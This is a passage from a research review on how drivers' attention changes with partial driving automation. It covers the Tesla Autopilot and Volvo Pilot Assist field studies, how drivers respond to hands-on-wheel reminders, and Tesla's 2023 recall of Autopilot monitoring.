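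*Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* (2022) follows only two drivers over three years. The researchers combined video, location and vehicle data from 98 trips with Autopilot, totaling about 97 hours. They found that even small steering movements and speed changes led to disengagements. The design of the controls partly explains this finding. Drivers switch Autopilot off by turning the wheel or braking, so these movements are often the takeover itself rather than its cause.

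The type of road and the driver's experience were also associated with how likely the two drivers were to use the assistance. Their speed and the vehicles around them made little difference while they were traveling steadily, but interviewees mentioned heavy or complex traffic 80 times. Both results may be right, because steady travel excludes much of the difficult traffic the interviewees had in mind, and many of them were also talking about city streets. Two drivers are too few to show how owners in general change over three years, but a study this long can separate lasting habits from the novelty of the first month.

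### Does looking away before a planned takeover matter?

Morando and colleagues wrote that looking off the road does not automatically mean inattention, because it depends on the driving situation. They added that nobody knows how much attention a driver using automation needs to be at least as safe as a driver in a conventional car. Headlines in 2021 nevertheless presented their glance model as proof that Autopilot makes Tesla drivers inattentive. CleanTechnica replied that the drivers might be carefully looking away when it was safe, and that the research did not test this. Loveday (2021), in *New Tesla Autopilot Attention Study*, likewise saw no sign that such glances lead to more crashes.

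A two-second glance away from an empty, straight highway carries less risk than the same glance in dense traffic, and drivers adapt to some extent. The Tesla owners whom Anderson and colleagues filmed looked away barely more than usual when the car was about to turn. If many of the 290 takeovers were for lane changes or exits, the drivers knew what was coming and had time to prepare.

However, the researchers chose the 290 disengagements because they were not critical, so the lack of danger in them is not evidence that the glances were safe. Drivers also have a particular reason to look up when they plan to take over. If more than a fifth of glances down or to the center stack still lasted over two seconds around such moments, there is little reason to expect shorter glances in the middle of a long stretch on Autopilot, when drivers have no plan to take over.

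Drivers also judge how easy a road is from what they last saw and from earlier trips. Looking away for two or three seconds may be harmless almost every time, but a driver cannot plan for a stopped car that appears while they are looking down. Some owners look away for much longer on roads they consider easy. In *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, based on the same 103 interviews, one owner claimed to have gone 44 miles on a freeway without looking up. Another described taking 15 to 20 seconds to answer an email on familiar roads, long enough to travel more than 500 yards at 70 mph. That owner had also read a whole newspaper on a phone while driving a Honda Civic, so Autopilot did not create the habit.

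Disengagements are also limited as evidence about danger. Drivers who take over because they expect the automation to fail have been paying enough attention to see the problem coming. Drivers who miss a problem have no reason to take over if the car copes or the problem goes away, so the log contains no disengagement. This limitation applies to the 290 takeovers in the glance model and to the far larger set in *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, for which MIT researchers coded 18,928 disengagements to see whether drivers dealt with difficult situations in time.

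## How does behavior change over the first weeks of use?

Recordings of owners show little about how their habits formed, so researchers from MIT and IIHS lent Volvo S90s with Pilot Assist to commuters around Boston for four weeks each. Most of these commuters had never driven a car with adaptive cruise control (ACC), let alone partial automation.

In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) analyzed the first ten drivers. They counted a driver as inattentive when the driver was handling electronics, such as a phone or the center screen, or had both hands off the wheel. Drivers were less attentive with Pilot Assist on than in manual driving, but only in weeks 3 and 4. With ACC alone, they were about as attentive as in manual driving, or more so. The researchers suggested that drivers might be growing complacent as they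 became comfortable with the system.

After IIHS announced the result in *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, the researchers found errors in the coding of the Volvo video. They recoded all of it and dropped ten other drivers, who had borrowed Range Rovers with ACC only, because that footage had not been checked the same way. According to the correction in IIHS's 2020 announcement, drivers were more than 3 times as likely to be inattentive with Pilot Assist after a month as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel. The second figure probably compares Pilot Assist with manual driving rather than the end of the month with the beginning. In the team's later analysis of the same ten people, the odds of hands-off driving with Pilot Assist in weeks 3 and 4 were 17.4 times those in manual driving, but 9.6 times those in weeks 1 and 2.

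### Three groups of borrowers

The team kept lending out the two Volvos. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) compared 29 drivers in three groups: the original ten (group A), ten more (group B) and a final nine (group C). Volvo dealers updated the cars' software between groups A and B and again between B and C, though the researchers had not asked for either update.

Coders noted whether the driver was doing a visual-manual task and whether both hands were off the wheel, and the researchers analyzed the results second by second. The analysis included only driving above 25 mph on limited-access highways where the video was clear enough to code. Visual-manual activity now included eating, grooming, reaching for objects and reading, as well as using a phone or the car's controls.

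| Group and weeks | Pilot Assist driving analyzed | Visual-manual activity with Pilot Assist | The same, in minutes | Visual-manual activity in manual driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, weeks 1–2 | 1.6 hours | 5.7% | 5 | 12.1% |
| A, weeks 3–4 | 1.0 hours | 18.8% | 11 | 16.8% |
| B, weeks 1–2 | 2.4 hours | 7.4% | 11 | 12.8% |
| B, weeks 3–4 | 0.6 hours | 24.7% | 9 | 9.6% |
| C, weeks 1–2 | 18.0 hours | 31.8% | 343 | 15.2% |
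| C, weeks 3–4 | 7.9 hours | 33.7% | 160 | 18.7% |

At first, drivers in groups A and B did fewer other things with Pilot Assist on than when driving manually. By the second half of the month, the share of time they spent on visual-manual activity with it on had more than tripled. Group C drivers were busy with something else about a third of the time from the start, and that share hardly changed.

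After the rise, Group A was at 18.8% with Pilot Assist and 16.8% without it (odds ratio 1.21, interval 0.84 to 1.76). These drivers had lost their early caution, but overall they were not clearly busier with the automation than without it. Their odds of manipulating a phone, for instance to type, were nevertheless 3.35 times those in manual driving. Group B, in contrast, rose well above its manual level overall (odds ratio 3.32).

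The groups also differed in the kinds of distraction they took up. In group A, electronics use and non-electronic distractions such as eating both became more common with Pilot Assist. In group B, electronics use fell from 6.7% to 1.3% of the time, while eating, grooming and similar tasks rose from 1.1% to 24.0%. Greater trust in the car doesn't obviously explain why group B used electronics less. Reagan and colleagues mention press coverage of a proposed ban on handheld phones in Massachusetts as a possible influence on groups B and C.

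In group C, most of the activity with Pilot Assist involved phones or the car's controls. Across all their driving, these nine people held a phone 9.0% of the time but manipulated one 0.5% of the time. The coders recorded what drivers were doing but not where they were looking. Because someone can hold a phone while looking at the road, drivers who spent a third of the time on visual-manual activity did not necessarily look away for that long.

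### Hands off the wheel

Drivers mostly kept their hands on the wheel, as Pilot Assist requires. Group A took both hands off for 0.5% of their Pilot Assist driving in the first two weeks and 6.2% in the last two, and their average hands-off episode lengthened from 5.4 to 11.1 seconds. Group B almost never took both hands off. Group C drove hands-off 1.5% of the time at first and 2.0% later, usually for about four seconds at a time. That increase could easily be due to chance.

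Hands-off driving therefore increased in only one of the three groups, which Reagan and colleagues had reported on in 2021. It also did not track the other signs of inattention. Drivers in group B became much busier with other tasks while holding the wheel, and those in group C, the busiest group, took their hands off the wheel far less than group A did in its later weeks.

The second software update may have kept group C's episodes short. It added a picture of two hands on a wheel to the car's reminder, which turned red and sounded repeated tones if the driver ignored it. Volvo told the researchers that the updates also let drivers steer more before the lane centering switched to standby, which should make it easier to keep a hand on the wheel.

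### How little driving the percentages rest on

Group B's 24.7% represents a total of about nine minutes of activity across ten people. In the first two weeks, the same group spent about eleven minutes on such tasks with Pilot Assist on. The share of time more than tripled even though the minutes fell, because the group used Pilot Assist only a quarter as much in the second half of the month.

The largest effect in the comparison comes from these few minutes. In group B, the odds of eating, grooming or a similar task with Pilot Assist were 23.67 times as high in the second half as in the first, with an interval from 7.18 to 78.0. Episodes in the later period lasted 22 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 59 seconds, so the total time amounts to roughly two dozen episodes. One person eating for four or five minutes, among otherwise short episodes, could produce that spread and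 account for about half of the total time. Even the bottom of the interval is a large increase, but standard methods tend to make such intervals too narrow when there are only ten drivers.

There is even less data on group A's phone use. The percentages and average durations imply about two episodes of phone manipulation with Pilot Assist in the first half of the month and seven in the second. The odds ratio for that change is 6.57, with an interval from 0.04 to 1,065. The overall rise in group A's visual-manual activity is also uncertain, with an odds ratio of 3.28 and an interval from 0.96 to 11.2.

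Another problem is that the early and late driving may come from different people, which can raise the group's average even if no one becomes less attentive. Suppose that, with the automation on, cautious drivers always do other things 3% of the time and relaxed drivers 20%. If the cautious drivers account for three-quarters of the early hours, the group's average is about 7%. If they then lose interest in the system and account for only a quarter of the later hours, the average rises to about 16%.

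All three groups used Pilot Assist less in the second half. Reagan and colleagues think some people in group A tried the system cautiously and then gave it up, which would have exaggerated the contrast. Their statistical model does not fully correct for this. It would be better to follow only the drivers who kept using the system and compare each driver's later trips with their earlier ones, but a few minutes of data per person leave little to compare.

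The odds of visual-manual activity also rose in driving without any automation, by 39% in group A and 53% in group C from the first half of the month to the second, so part of the increase may come from drivers getting used to a borrowed car. A Utah trial summarized by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023) found that secondary tasks increased over the weeks whether or not the automation was on. But in group A the odds rose more with Pilot Assist than without it, and in group B they did not rise in manual driving. If these figures can be trusted, familiarity with the car is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

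### Why group C was different from the start

Group C has by far the most data, with nearly 26 hours of Pilot Assist use compared with less than 6 for the other two groups combined. Its high level of activity is therefore less likely to come from a few unusual trips, though it could still come from a few people. In weeks 3 and 4, the odds of a visual-manual task were 2.2 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving when calculated from the raw percentages, but only 1.34 times as high in the researchers' model, with an interval that includes 1. One likely reason for the difference is that some of the heaviest users of Pilot Assist also did the most other things while driving.

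Several things besides the people had changed by the time group C took part:

- **Software.** After the first update, the lane centering stayed on through curves and tunnels, and past exits, where it had often dropped out before. Group B had this update too and still barely used the system.
- **Training.** Groups A and B heard mostly Volvo's own explanations, which stressed where the system works and where it does not. Then they tried it themselves. For group C, the researcher stressed the benefits and demonstrated the system before the participant took the wheel.
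- **Recruitment.** The first 20 drivers commuted five days a week, with at least half an hour of highway each way. For group C, the researchers asked instead for at least 100 miles of highway commuting a week, over three or four days.

Any of these could have made group C more relaxed about the automation, and since they changed together, the data cannot separate them.

The amount of use may matter more than the number of days. In the first two weeks, the average driver in group C contributed two hours of Pilot Assist driving to the analysis, compared with about 10 minutes in group A and 14 in group B. Groups A and B did not reach two hours even by the end of the month. If caution wears off after a certain amount of use, group C may have gone through the same change within its first few trips, which a two-week average would hide.

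In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest that driving a lot on roads where the system performs well may have led group C to take up other tasks sooner. Splitting group C's first two weeks into single days would help test this. If this explanation is right, the first day or two should look like the early weeks of groups A and B, but if the training made the difference, these drivers should have been doing other tasks from the first trip.

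### Counting hours instead of weeks

In their 2023 reanalysis of 82 of the Washington-area borrowers, Klauer and colleagues had already divided drivers' experience into the first 3 hours with the automation on, hours 3 to 8, and everything after 8 hours. They expected most of the change to come early, as it does when people learn a skill. Each doubling of practice tends to bring the same proportional improvement, so the second hour helps as much as the eight hours after the eighth.

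Klauer and colleagues looked at high-risk tasks, such as texting, that an earlier study of manual driving had linked to crashes. Drivers did these tasks more often from phase to phase when the automation was on, and less often when it was available but off. The difference between the two trends was statistically significant. This is better evidence than the Volvo trials provide that the automation itself matters, because drivers who were merely getting used to a borrowed car should have done more of these tasks in both conditions.

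The two opposite trends also suggest that drivers may have learned to save their texting for when the car was steering. In that case, they might not text more in total, and they would be choosing the moment deliberately instead of gradually forgetting to watch the road, which is a different change from the one in the laboratory experiments on complacency. Whether this is safer depends on how well they choose the moment and how often the automation fails.

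Klauer and colleagues discuss risk allostasis, the theory that drivers try to keep the demands of driving within a comfortable range. The theory predicts that when automation makes driving easier, drivers will add something, such as a task or more speed. The measured speeds fit this prediction. Relative to the speed limit, borrowers drove about 4.6 mph faster with the automation on than with it available but off, and experienced owners drove about 2.7 mph faster. But drivers also tend to switch the automation on when traffic flows freely, which would produce a difference in speed without any change in what they find comfortable.

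Measuring experience in hours of use does not rule out selection bias. Only drivers who used the automation for more than eight hours could appear in the last phase, and these drivers may have been more willing to text with it on from the start. The falling trend with the automation off makes this less likely to be the full explanation, unless these drivers were also unusually careful when driving manually.

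In *Exploring Driver Distraction in Adaptation to Lower Levels of Automation*, Antin, Klauer and colleagues studied 14 people in their seventies who borrowed similar cars for six weeks in a more rural part of Virginia. None of them used the automation for more than three hours in that time, so the researchers could not analyze how their behavior changed. During those first hours, the older drivers looked away less than the borrowers aged 25 to 54, and they were less likely to do a secondary task with the automation on.

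### Do drivers pass through phases?

Before these analyses, Dunn and colleagues had proposed that drivers pass through stages as they get to know the automation. They started from a two-phase model that Saad and colleagues published in 2004. In the learning phase, drivers learn what a new system does and where its limits are, mostly by encountering different situations on the road. In the integration phase, the system is part of their everyday driving, and unintended changes in behavior can take hold.

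Dunn and colleagues expanded this into three phases. In the "novelty" phase, people test the system in live traffic and do not fully trust it. In the second, they know how to operate it and may begin to rely on it too much. In the third, they are experienced and have so little to do that they may become drowsy or inattentive, especially if nothing has gone wrong so far.

The proposal rests on the contrast between the owners and the borrowers around Washington. The analysis covered 30 of the 50 owners, because the software could not reliably read the dashboard displays in the other cars. These owners averaged 50 hours of partial automation during the study, while the borrowers averaged just under 10. The owners did a secondary task in 58% of epochs with the automation on and 47% with it available but off. The borrowers showed the opposite pattern, with 60% when it was on and 69% when it was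 off. Dunn and colleagues concluded that the borrowers were still in the novelty phase and the owners had left it.

With the automation on, however, the two groups did secondary tasks about equally often. In manual driving, the borrowers did them much more often than the owners. Part of that gap comes from the method, since the borrowers' epochs lasted 15 seconds and the owners' only 10, but the longer epochs should have raised the borrowers' figures in both conditions. It is hard to see why a lack of trust in the automation would make people do more secondary tasks while driving manually, unless they were delaying those tasks until they had switched it off.

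The owners and the borrowers were different people, so comparing them cannot separate any effect of experience from the other differences between the groups. The owners had chosen their cars and told the researchers that they trusted the systems, but they may have trusted them just as much on the first day. People who disliked the automation would have been less likely to buy it or keep using it. The borrowers also got about an hour and a half of training, which the owners did not. Several of the owners' cars had lane keeping assistance instead of lane centering. The owners' ages ranged up to 77, and the borrowers' only to 54.

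To show that individuals pass through phases, researchers would need to see the same person behave one way early on and another way later. Dunn and colleagues looked separately at five owners who had owned their cars for less than three months when the study began. Without them, the odds ratio for visual or manual tasks among the remaining owners was about 2, compared with 1.8 for everyone. The difference is in the direction the model predicts, but the interval around the 1.8 runs from 1.2 to 2.7, so such a small difference is very weak evidence for the model.

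Two other findings fit the model poorly. It predicts drowsiness among experienced users, but drowsiness was more common among the borrowers. They met the researchers' definition of drowsiness in 5.4% of the epochs checked with partial automation on, compared with about 0.6% for the owners. The contrast between owners and borrowers that the phases were meant to explain also weakened in Klauer and colleagues' matched reanalysis, in which the borrowers, too, looked away for longer with the automation on.

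The timing is also doubtful. Dunn and colleagues assumed that the novelty phase lasts at least several weeks and that the borrowers therefore never left it. But Klauer and colleagues found that the behavior of the same pool of borrowers changed within their four weeks, and the Volvo drivers in groups A and B seem to have lost their initial caution after much less use. An early cautious period is plausible for many newcomers, but group C suggests that it can be very short or absent. There is no good evidence yet for a boundary between the second and third phases.

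### What happens after the first month

Behavior should level off if most of the change comes early, and in Group C it appeared to. The odds of visual-manual activity with Pilot Assist barely differed between the two halves of the month (odds ratio 0.91, interval 0.69 to 1.21). But a month is too short to show whether a plateau lasts, and among the Washington borrowers, high-risk tasks were still more common after eight hours than before.

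Stapel, Happee and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the usage of supervised driving automation in naturalistic conditions*, analyzed ten newcomers to partial automation in the Netherlands who borrowed a Tesla or a BMW. The researchers asked them to drive manually for a month, and filmed them during that time as well as afterward. The drivers then used the automation as they wished for about two months, in some cases nearly three. On highways, partial automation was on for 63% of the time in the Teslas and 57% in the BMWs. Drivers' use of it changed little over the period, although they drove manually somewhat more from the seventh week on.

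The researchers found no lasting change in how much drivers moved their heads while using the automation, but this is weak evidence that attention stayed the same. They had hoped to infer what each driver was looking at from head position, but their software was right only 69% of the time, which they judged too inaccurate to use. They instead measured how widely the head turned. A driver can read a phone for longer without turning the head more widely, and the measure could also rise because a driver was checking mirrors more carefully.

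Once the automation was available, drivers turned their heads more widely in manual driving than they had during the initial month of manual driving, probably because they now drove manually mainly where they had to look around, for example to change lanes. With partial automation on, they turned their heads less than in this later manual driving but about as much as in the initial month. In studies that start when the automation is already available, researchers could mistake the difference between automated and manual driving for an effect of the automation on attention.

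Stapel and colleagues also cite two studies of ACC that found different time scales for learning. Drivers' understanding of the system settled within 3.5 hours of use in one study, while users in the other were still refining their knowledge of its limits over the first ten months. Both findings could be true, because people can learn the ordinary operation of a system in a few trips but have to wait to encounter rare failures. Drivers may therefore settle into habits long before they have seen the situations that would justify or correct those habits.

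More recent studies also don't show how the same drivers change after the first month. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2025) followed 14 people new to Autopilot, but again for a month, and focused on how they responded to the car's alerts. The 2026 analysis by Klauer, Dunn and colleagues compared experienced users with a separate group who were new to the automation. The newcomers took longer over tasks on the center stack and instrument panel. This suggests that experience may shorten some tasks even if people do them more often, though the experienced drivers may simply have known their own cars' controls better.

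Researchers do not yet know whether drivers' attention levels off, keeps declining or partly recovers after the first months. Antin and colleagues think that full adaptation could take several months, particularly for people who use the automation only on occasional long trips. A larger study is under way at Virginia Tech, where researchers observed more than 230 drivers for up to 18 months each. According to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025), the study will compare driving with the automation on and off, and examine whether people switch the automation on because they are about to do something else or are getting sleepy. The published plan does not mention comparing each driver's early months with later ones, although recordings of that length should make this possible.

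## What do drivers learn from reminders to hold the wheel?

A driver new to partial automation may go months without seeing it fail dangerously, but a car that requires hands on the wheel may show an attention reminder every few minutes. Drivers therefore get far more feedback from reminders than from failures. They could learn from the reminders to keep supervising, or they could learn how long they can stop supervising before the car responds.

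In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller and colleagues studied what drivers learn from these reminders. The 14 participants had never used partial automation. Twelve were men, and the average age was 39. Each borrowed a 2020 Tesla Model 3 from MIT for a month and got half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of practice on the road.

### How Autopilot's reminders escalated

These cars had a camera facing the driver, but Autopilot did not yet use it for monitoring and still relied on steering force. Drivers could also satisfy the system without steering by turning one of the small dials on the wheel, which normally adjust things like the set speed. If Autopilot detected neither for long enough, it began a sequence of alerts:

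| Stage | Center screen | Sound | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Small gray hands on a wheel, a written instruction to turn the wheel slightly, a flashing blue light | None | None |
| Second | The hands turn red and the light flashes faster | One short tone | None |
| Third | As in the second stage | Two short tones | None |
| Fourth | Large red hands and a notice that automatic steering is unavailable for the rest of the drive | Continuous tone | The car slows down, and the driver is locked out for the rest of the trip |

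The first stage could last about 15 seconds and the second about 10, but Autopilot sometimes escalated sooner. In three cases it went straight from the first stage to the fourth. The Model 3's only display is the center screen, so a driver looking down at a phone could easily miss the silent first stage.

The European rule for systems that require hands on the wheel starts with a silent warning, as Tesla's system did. According to *Test procedure for the evaluation of partially automated driving HMI*, the car must show a visual warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel, add sound or vibration after 15 more, and switch the automation off after another 30.

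### More first alerts, fewer escalations

The 14 drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 alerts, 98% of which ended in the first stage. The table gives the number of lockouts and the researchers' estimates for each week.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-stage alerts per 1,000 miles | 262 | 284 | 328 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
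| Average length of a first-stage alert | 3.45 s | 3.00 s | 3.00 s | 3.08 s |
| Lockouts | 9 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

At 65 mph, the week 4 rate equals slightly more than one alert every three minutes. First-stage alerts rose by 26% over the month (interval 15% to 38%), while escalated alerts fell by 64% (interval 23% to 83%). In *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) also found that warnings became more frequent with prolonged use.

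The Tesla results are probably less certain than their intervals suggest. Drivers averaged 276 alerts each, with a standard deviation of 381. With 14 drivers, a spread that wide requires at least one to have had more than 750 alerts, about a fifth of the total. The statistical model allowed each driver a different baseline but applied the same proportional change from week to week to everyone. If one driver with a fifth of the alerts doubled their rate and nobody else changed, the total would rise by about 20%, which is most of the increase the researchers found.

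### Many drivers were already touching the wheel

In 52% of the first-stage epochs in which coders could see the driver's hands, at least one hand was already on the wheel when the alert began. The coders counted any touch, even one too light for the sensor to register. An alert is therefore an imperfect sign of inattention. A driver who is watching the road could trigger one by holding the wheel too lightly, and a firmer grip might prevent one even if the driver is reading a message.

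The share of alerts that began with a hand on the wheel fell from 80% in week 1 to 43% in week 4. As a rough estimate from these shares and the weekly alert rates, alerts that began with a hand on the wheel fell from about 210 to 142 per 1,000 miles, while those that began with both hands off more than tripled, from about 52 to 189. The decrease partly offset the increase, so first-stage alerts rose only 26% overall.

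Autopilot's design may have encouraged drivers to let go of the wheel. According to IIHS's *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road*, Autopilot canceled lane centering when the driver made even a minor steering adjustment. Drivers who gripped the wheel firmly could turn lane centering off by accident, and they could still get a reminder if they held it lightly. Drivers have less reason to hold the wheel if they get reminders even when they are holding it.

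### Did drivers learn to respond faster?

According to the published paper's abstract, people "learned to respond quicker to alerts," which led to fewer escalations. First-stage alerts got about half a second shorter after the first week. But drivers with both hands off the wheel took about as long to put one back in week 4 (2.81 seconds after the alert began) as in week 1 (2.77 seconds).

Both results make sense if drivers learned how to end an alert but did not react any faster. In the first week, most alerts appeared while the driver was already touching the wheel. People new to the system may need a moment to work out that they have to move the wheel, not just hold it. Once drivers knew that nudging the wheel or turning the dial was enough, they could end these alerts sooner. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing the length of alerts from week to week, separately for drivers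 with and without a hand on the wheel.

Confusion may also have caused some early escalations. Drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 31 of the 46 escalated epochs in which coders could see their hands, and at the start of eight of the nine that ended in a lockout. Drivers who held the wheel without turning it could have triggered some of the lockouts, though Mueller and colleagues attribute them to prolonged inattention.

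Drivers were also more distracted before escalated alerts, spending 49% of the preceding ten seconds on tasks unrelated to driving, compared with 26% before first-stage alerts. In the researchers' model, each additional 10 percentage points of time on such tasks raised the odds of escalation by 9%. At that rate, the odds would be about 2.4 times as high for a driver who spent all of the time on these tasks as for one who spent none. The model included only 30 escalated alerts and showed no clear relationship between escalation and looking away from the road.

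About one alert in 22 escalated in week 1, compared with one in 124 in week 4. Drivers typically ended an alert within about three seconds, but in the sequences that escalated, the first stage lasted 13 seconds on average. Escalations fell because drivers less often left an alert unanswered for that long, and a faster average response would not explain much of the fall.

### The reminders changed hands more than eyes

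After a first-stage alert to hold the wheel, drivers held it somewhat more but did not look at the road any more than before. Coders examined the ten seconds before each alert, the alert itself and the ten seconds after it. Drivers had both hands off the wheel for 48% of the time before first-stage alerts and 35% after. They looked at the road, mirrors and windows for 77% of the time before and 74% after, and did tasks unrelated to driving for 26% of the time before and 23% after.

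During the alert itself, the share of time drivers spent looking at the road, mirrors and windows fell to 56%, while the share spent looking at the center screen rose from 12% to 32%. Over a three-second alert, drivers watched the road for about 0.6 seconds less. The drop is small and brief, but it happens hundreds of times per thousand miles. It occurs because the alert is a silent message on a screen beside the driver.

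Escalated alerts did not make drivers stop unrelated tasks either. Drivers spent 49% of the ten seconds before these alerts on such tasks and 47% of the ten seconds after, though these figures come from only a few dozen alerts. The Volvo drivers in group C, whose cars had the more insistent reminder, also kept their hands on the wheel while doing other things.

Around first-stage alerts, the share of time drivers spent with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between weeks 1 and 4. The shares spent on tasks unrelated to driving and on looking away from the road rose by 9 points each. When drivers let go of the wheel again within ten seconds of an alert, they did so about 1.1 seconds sooner in week 4 than in week 1.

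The rise in off-road glances nearly disappears if looks at the center screen also count as off-road. Mueller and colleagues counted looks down or over the shoulder as off-road and put the center screen in its own category. The share of time spent looking at the screen fell by 8 percentage points, while the off-road share rose by 9. Around alerts, drivers therefore watched the road about as much as before but replaced looks at the screen with looks down, perhaps at a phone. Looks at the screen probably fell partly because drivers new to a Model 3 must find everything, including their speed, on an unfamiliar screen, and need to look at it less once they know the layout.

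These figures also describe only the moments around alerts. Each epoch includes an alert, which lasted about three seconds on average, and the ten seconds on either side. Together, the epochs cover roughly an eighth of the time it would take to drive 12,161 miles at 60 mph. More of the later alerts began with the driver's hands off the wheel, and people who have let go may be more likely to be holding a phone. Tasks could therefore become more common around alerts even if drivers did no more of them over a whole trip.

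### Waiting for the alert

In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, blamed the reminders for training people to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds." According to the article, drivers learned the timing of the reminders so they could keep doing other things and stop the alerts before they escalated.

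According to Mueller and colleagues, the earlier study *Evaluate driver response to active warning system in level-2 automated vehicles* (Atwood, Guo and Blanco, 2019) found that after fairly brief exposure, drivers developed an internal sense of when reminders would begin. A driver with an accurate sense of this timing would nudge the wheel just before the reminder and so trigger fewer alerts. The Tesla borrowers triggered more alerts, which suggests that many of them let go and waited for a reminder before moving the wheel.

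Some may have done both. If warnings come at least every 30 seconds, as Tesla has said, a driver who held the wheel only to answer them would trigger at least 1,600 alerts per 1,000 miles at 65 mph, about five times the rate in week 4. So for most of the distance, drivers either kept some force on the wheel or moved it before a reminder appeared. The alert log does not show which they did, and it would not include a driver who had learned the interval well enough to move the wheel before every reminder.

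The way drivers ended alerts also fits Harkey's description. In two-thirds of cases they nudged the wheel, 126 times with a knee or another part of the body, and in 14% they turned a dial. None of these movements requires looking up. A simple calculation shows how little a momentary nudge achieves. If a driver lets go for *T* seconds before the reminder, takes *r* seconds to respond and then holds the wheel for *h* seconds, the share of time with hands off is

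$$s = \frac{T + r}{T + r + h}$$

Drivers in this study held the wheel for an average of 1.6 seconds before letting go again. If a reminder comes after 30 seconds without hands on the wheel and the driver responds in 2.8 seconds, the hands are off the wheel 95% of the time. A reminder after 10 seconds would shorten the longest stretch without hands from about 33 seconds to 13, which could matter in an emergency, but the hands would still be off the wheel 89% of the time.

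IIHS points out that the effect on safety is hard to measure. Longer lapses carry more risk, so frequent short ones may be an improvement. But lapses can come so close together that the attention between them is of little use, as in the San Antonio crash.

### Did the threat of a lockout work?

Mueller and colleagues see the fall in escalated alerts as evidence that firm consequences change behavior. In an earlier survey that they cite, regular users of partial automation found ordinary reminders only mildly annoying but disliked measures such as lockout much more. People with these preferences would be expected to let the first alert appear but respond before the alerts escalated, and the weekly rates fit that pattern. On this view, drivers learned that first-stage alerts carried no penalty, so they triggered more of them.

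The evidence that lockouts deter people is weaker. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, but one driver had 12 of the 16 and three others had the remaining four. The other ten drivers were never locked out, so lockouts could have influenced them only if they knew about or suspected the penalty. The study also had no comparison group that received the same reminders without lockouts, so it can't show how much of the fall in escalations came from wanting to avoid the penalty and how much from learning what the gray hands meant.

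The driver with 12 lockouts must have had at least five in the first week, because the other three drivers had only four between them all month. After losing Autopilot for the rest of a trip, this driver still lost it again on later trips, although less often as the weeks passed. The penalty was mild in that Autopilot was available again on the next trip.

Some drivers may not have understood the lockout. Three of the four who were locked out tried to turn Autopilot back on during the same trip. Two of them did so within two seconds at least once, probably before reading the notice. In the researchers' survey, many owners misunderstood lockout, including some whose cars have it. A lockout keeps the automation off for the rest of the trip even if the driver doesn't understand it, but a driver who doesn't understand it is less likely to behave differently the next day.

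Mueller and colleagues suggest starting reminders earlier, escalating them faster, and accounting for how many alerts the driver has already triggered on the trip. The last change would penalize drivers who repeatedly rely on the first stage. Other carmakers have similar weaknesses. In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, Mueller said that many vehicles lack reminders that are early and forceful enough.

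### What Tesla changed

The study cars ran software from 2021 and 2022, and Tesla has since changed its reminders considerably. In December 2023 it recalled 2,031,220 cars in the United States, after an investigation that began with eleven incidents involving stopped emergency vehicles. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) says that Autopilot's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse" in certain circumstances. Tesla did not agree with the analysis by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, but recalled the cars to settle the matter.

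The remedy was a software update. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), it had five parts:

- An optional setting makes a single pull of the stalk turn on steering and cruise control together. With this setting, a driver who accidentally overrides the steering also switches off the cruise control, so the car slows noticeably and the driver is less likely to think it is still steering.
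- Monitoring becomes stricter when the car approaches traffic lights or stop signs away from highways.
- Monitoring also increases just after the driver turns Autopilot on.
- Drivers lose Autopilot for a week after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera.
- In the Model 3 and Model Y, the alert text is larger and higher on the center screen.

Probably only one of the 14 drivers in the study would have had Autopilot suspended because of lockouts alone. If each lockout counted as a forced disengagement, the driver with 12 would have reached even the higher limit in the first week, while nobody else had more than two. But NHTSA describes a strike system in which frequent warnings can also count toward a suspension. Drivers who answer every first-stage alert promptly could still lose Autopilot if they trigger too many, which gives them less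 reason to wait for the reminder.

NHTSA doubted that the remedy was enough and opened a new inquiry in 2024. By May, it had counted 20 crashes of cars with the update installed, including nine in which the car hit something in its path. Without knowing the miles driven, we can't tell whether crashes became more or less frequent. The agency's testers also covered the camera and compared cars before and after the update, and they found no difference in when the warnings began. When the car has to rely on steering force, the first alert may therefore come as late as it did before the recall.

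NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly counts of hands-on-wheel warnings and for the miles driven with and without the recall update. Such figures could show whether warnings per mile fell after the update, but not whether drivers watched the road more. No published study appears to compare drivers' behavior before and after the recall. Comparing updated cars with unmodified ones would now be difficult, because 98.8% of the recalled cars had the update by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

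Tesla has largely stopped using steering force to judge drivers' attention in Full Self-Driving (Supervised). Electrek (2024) reported that the cabin camera became the main method from version 12.4. Drivers are still reminded to move the wheel if the car has no cabin camera or the camera cannot confirm that they are attentive. According to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla eases driver monitoring system in latest FSD update*, Tesla loosened the new monitoring in 2025 so that brief glances away were less likely to trigger a warning. Drivers had complained that the system was too strict.

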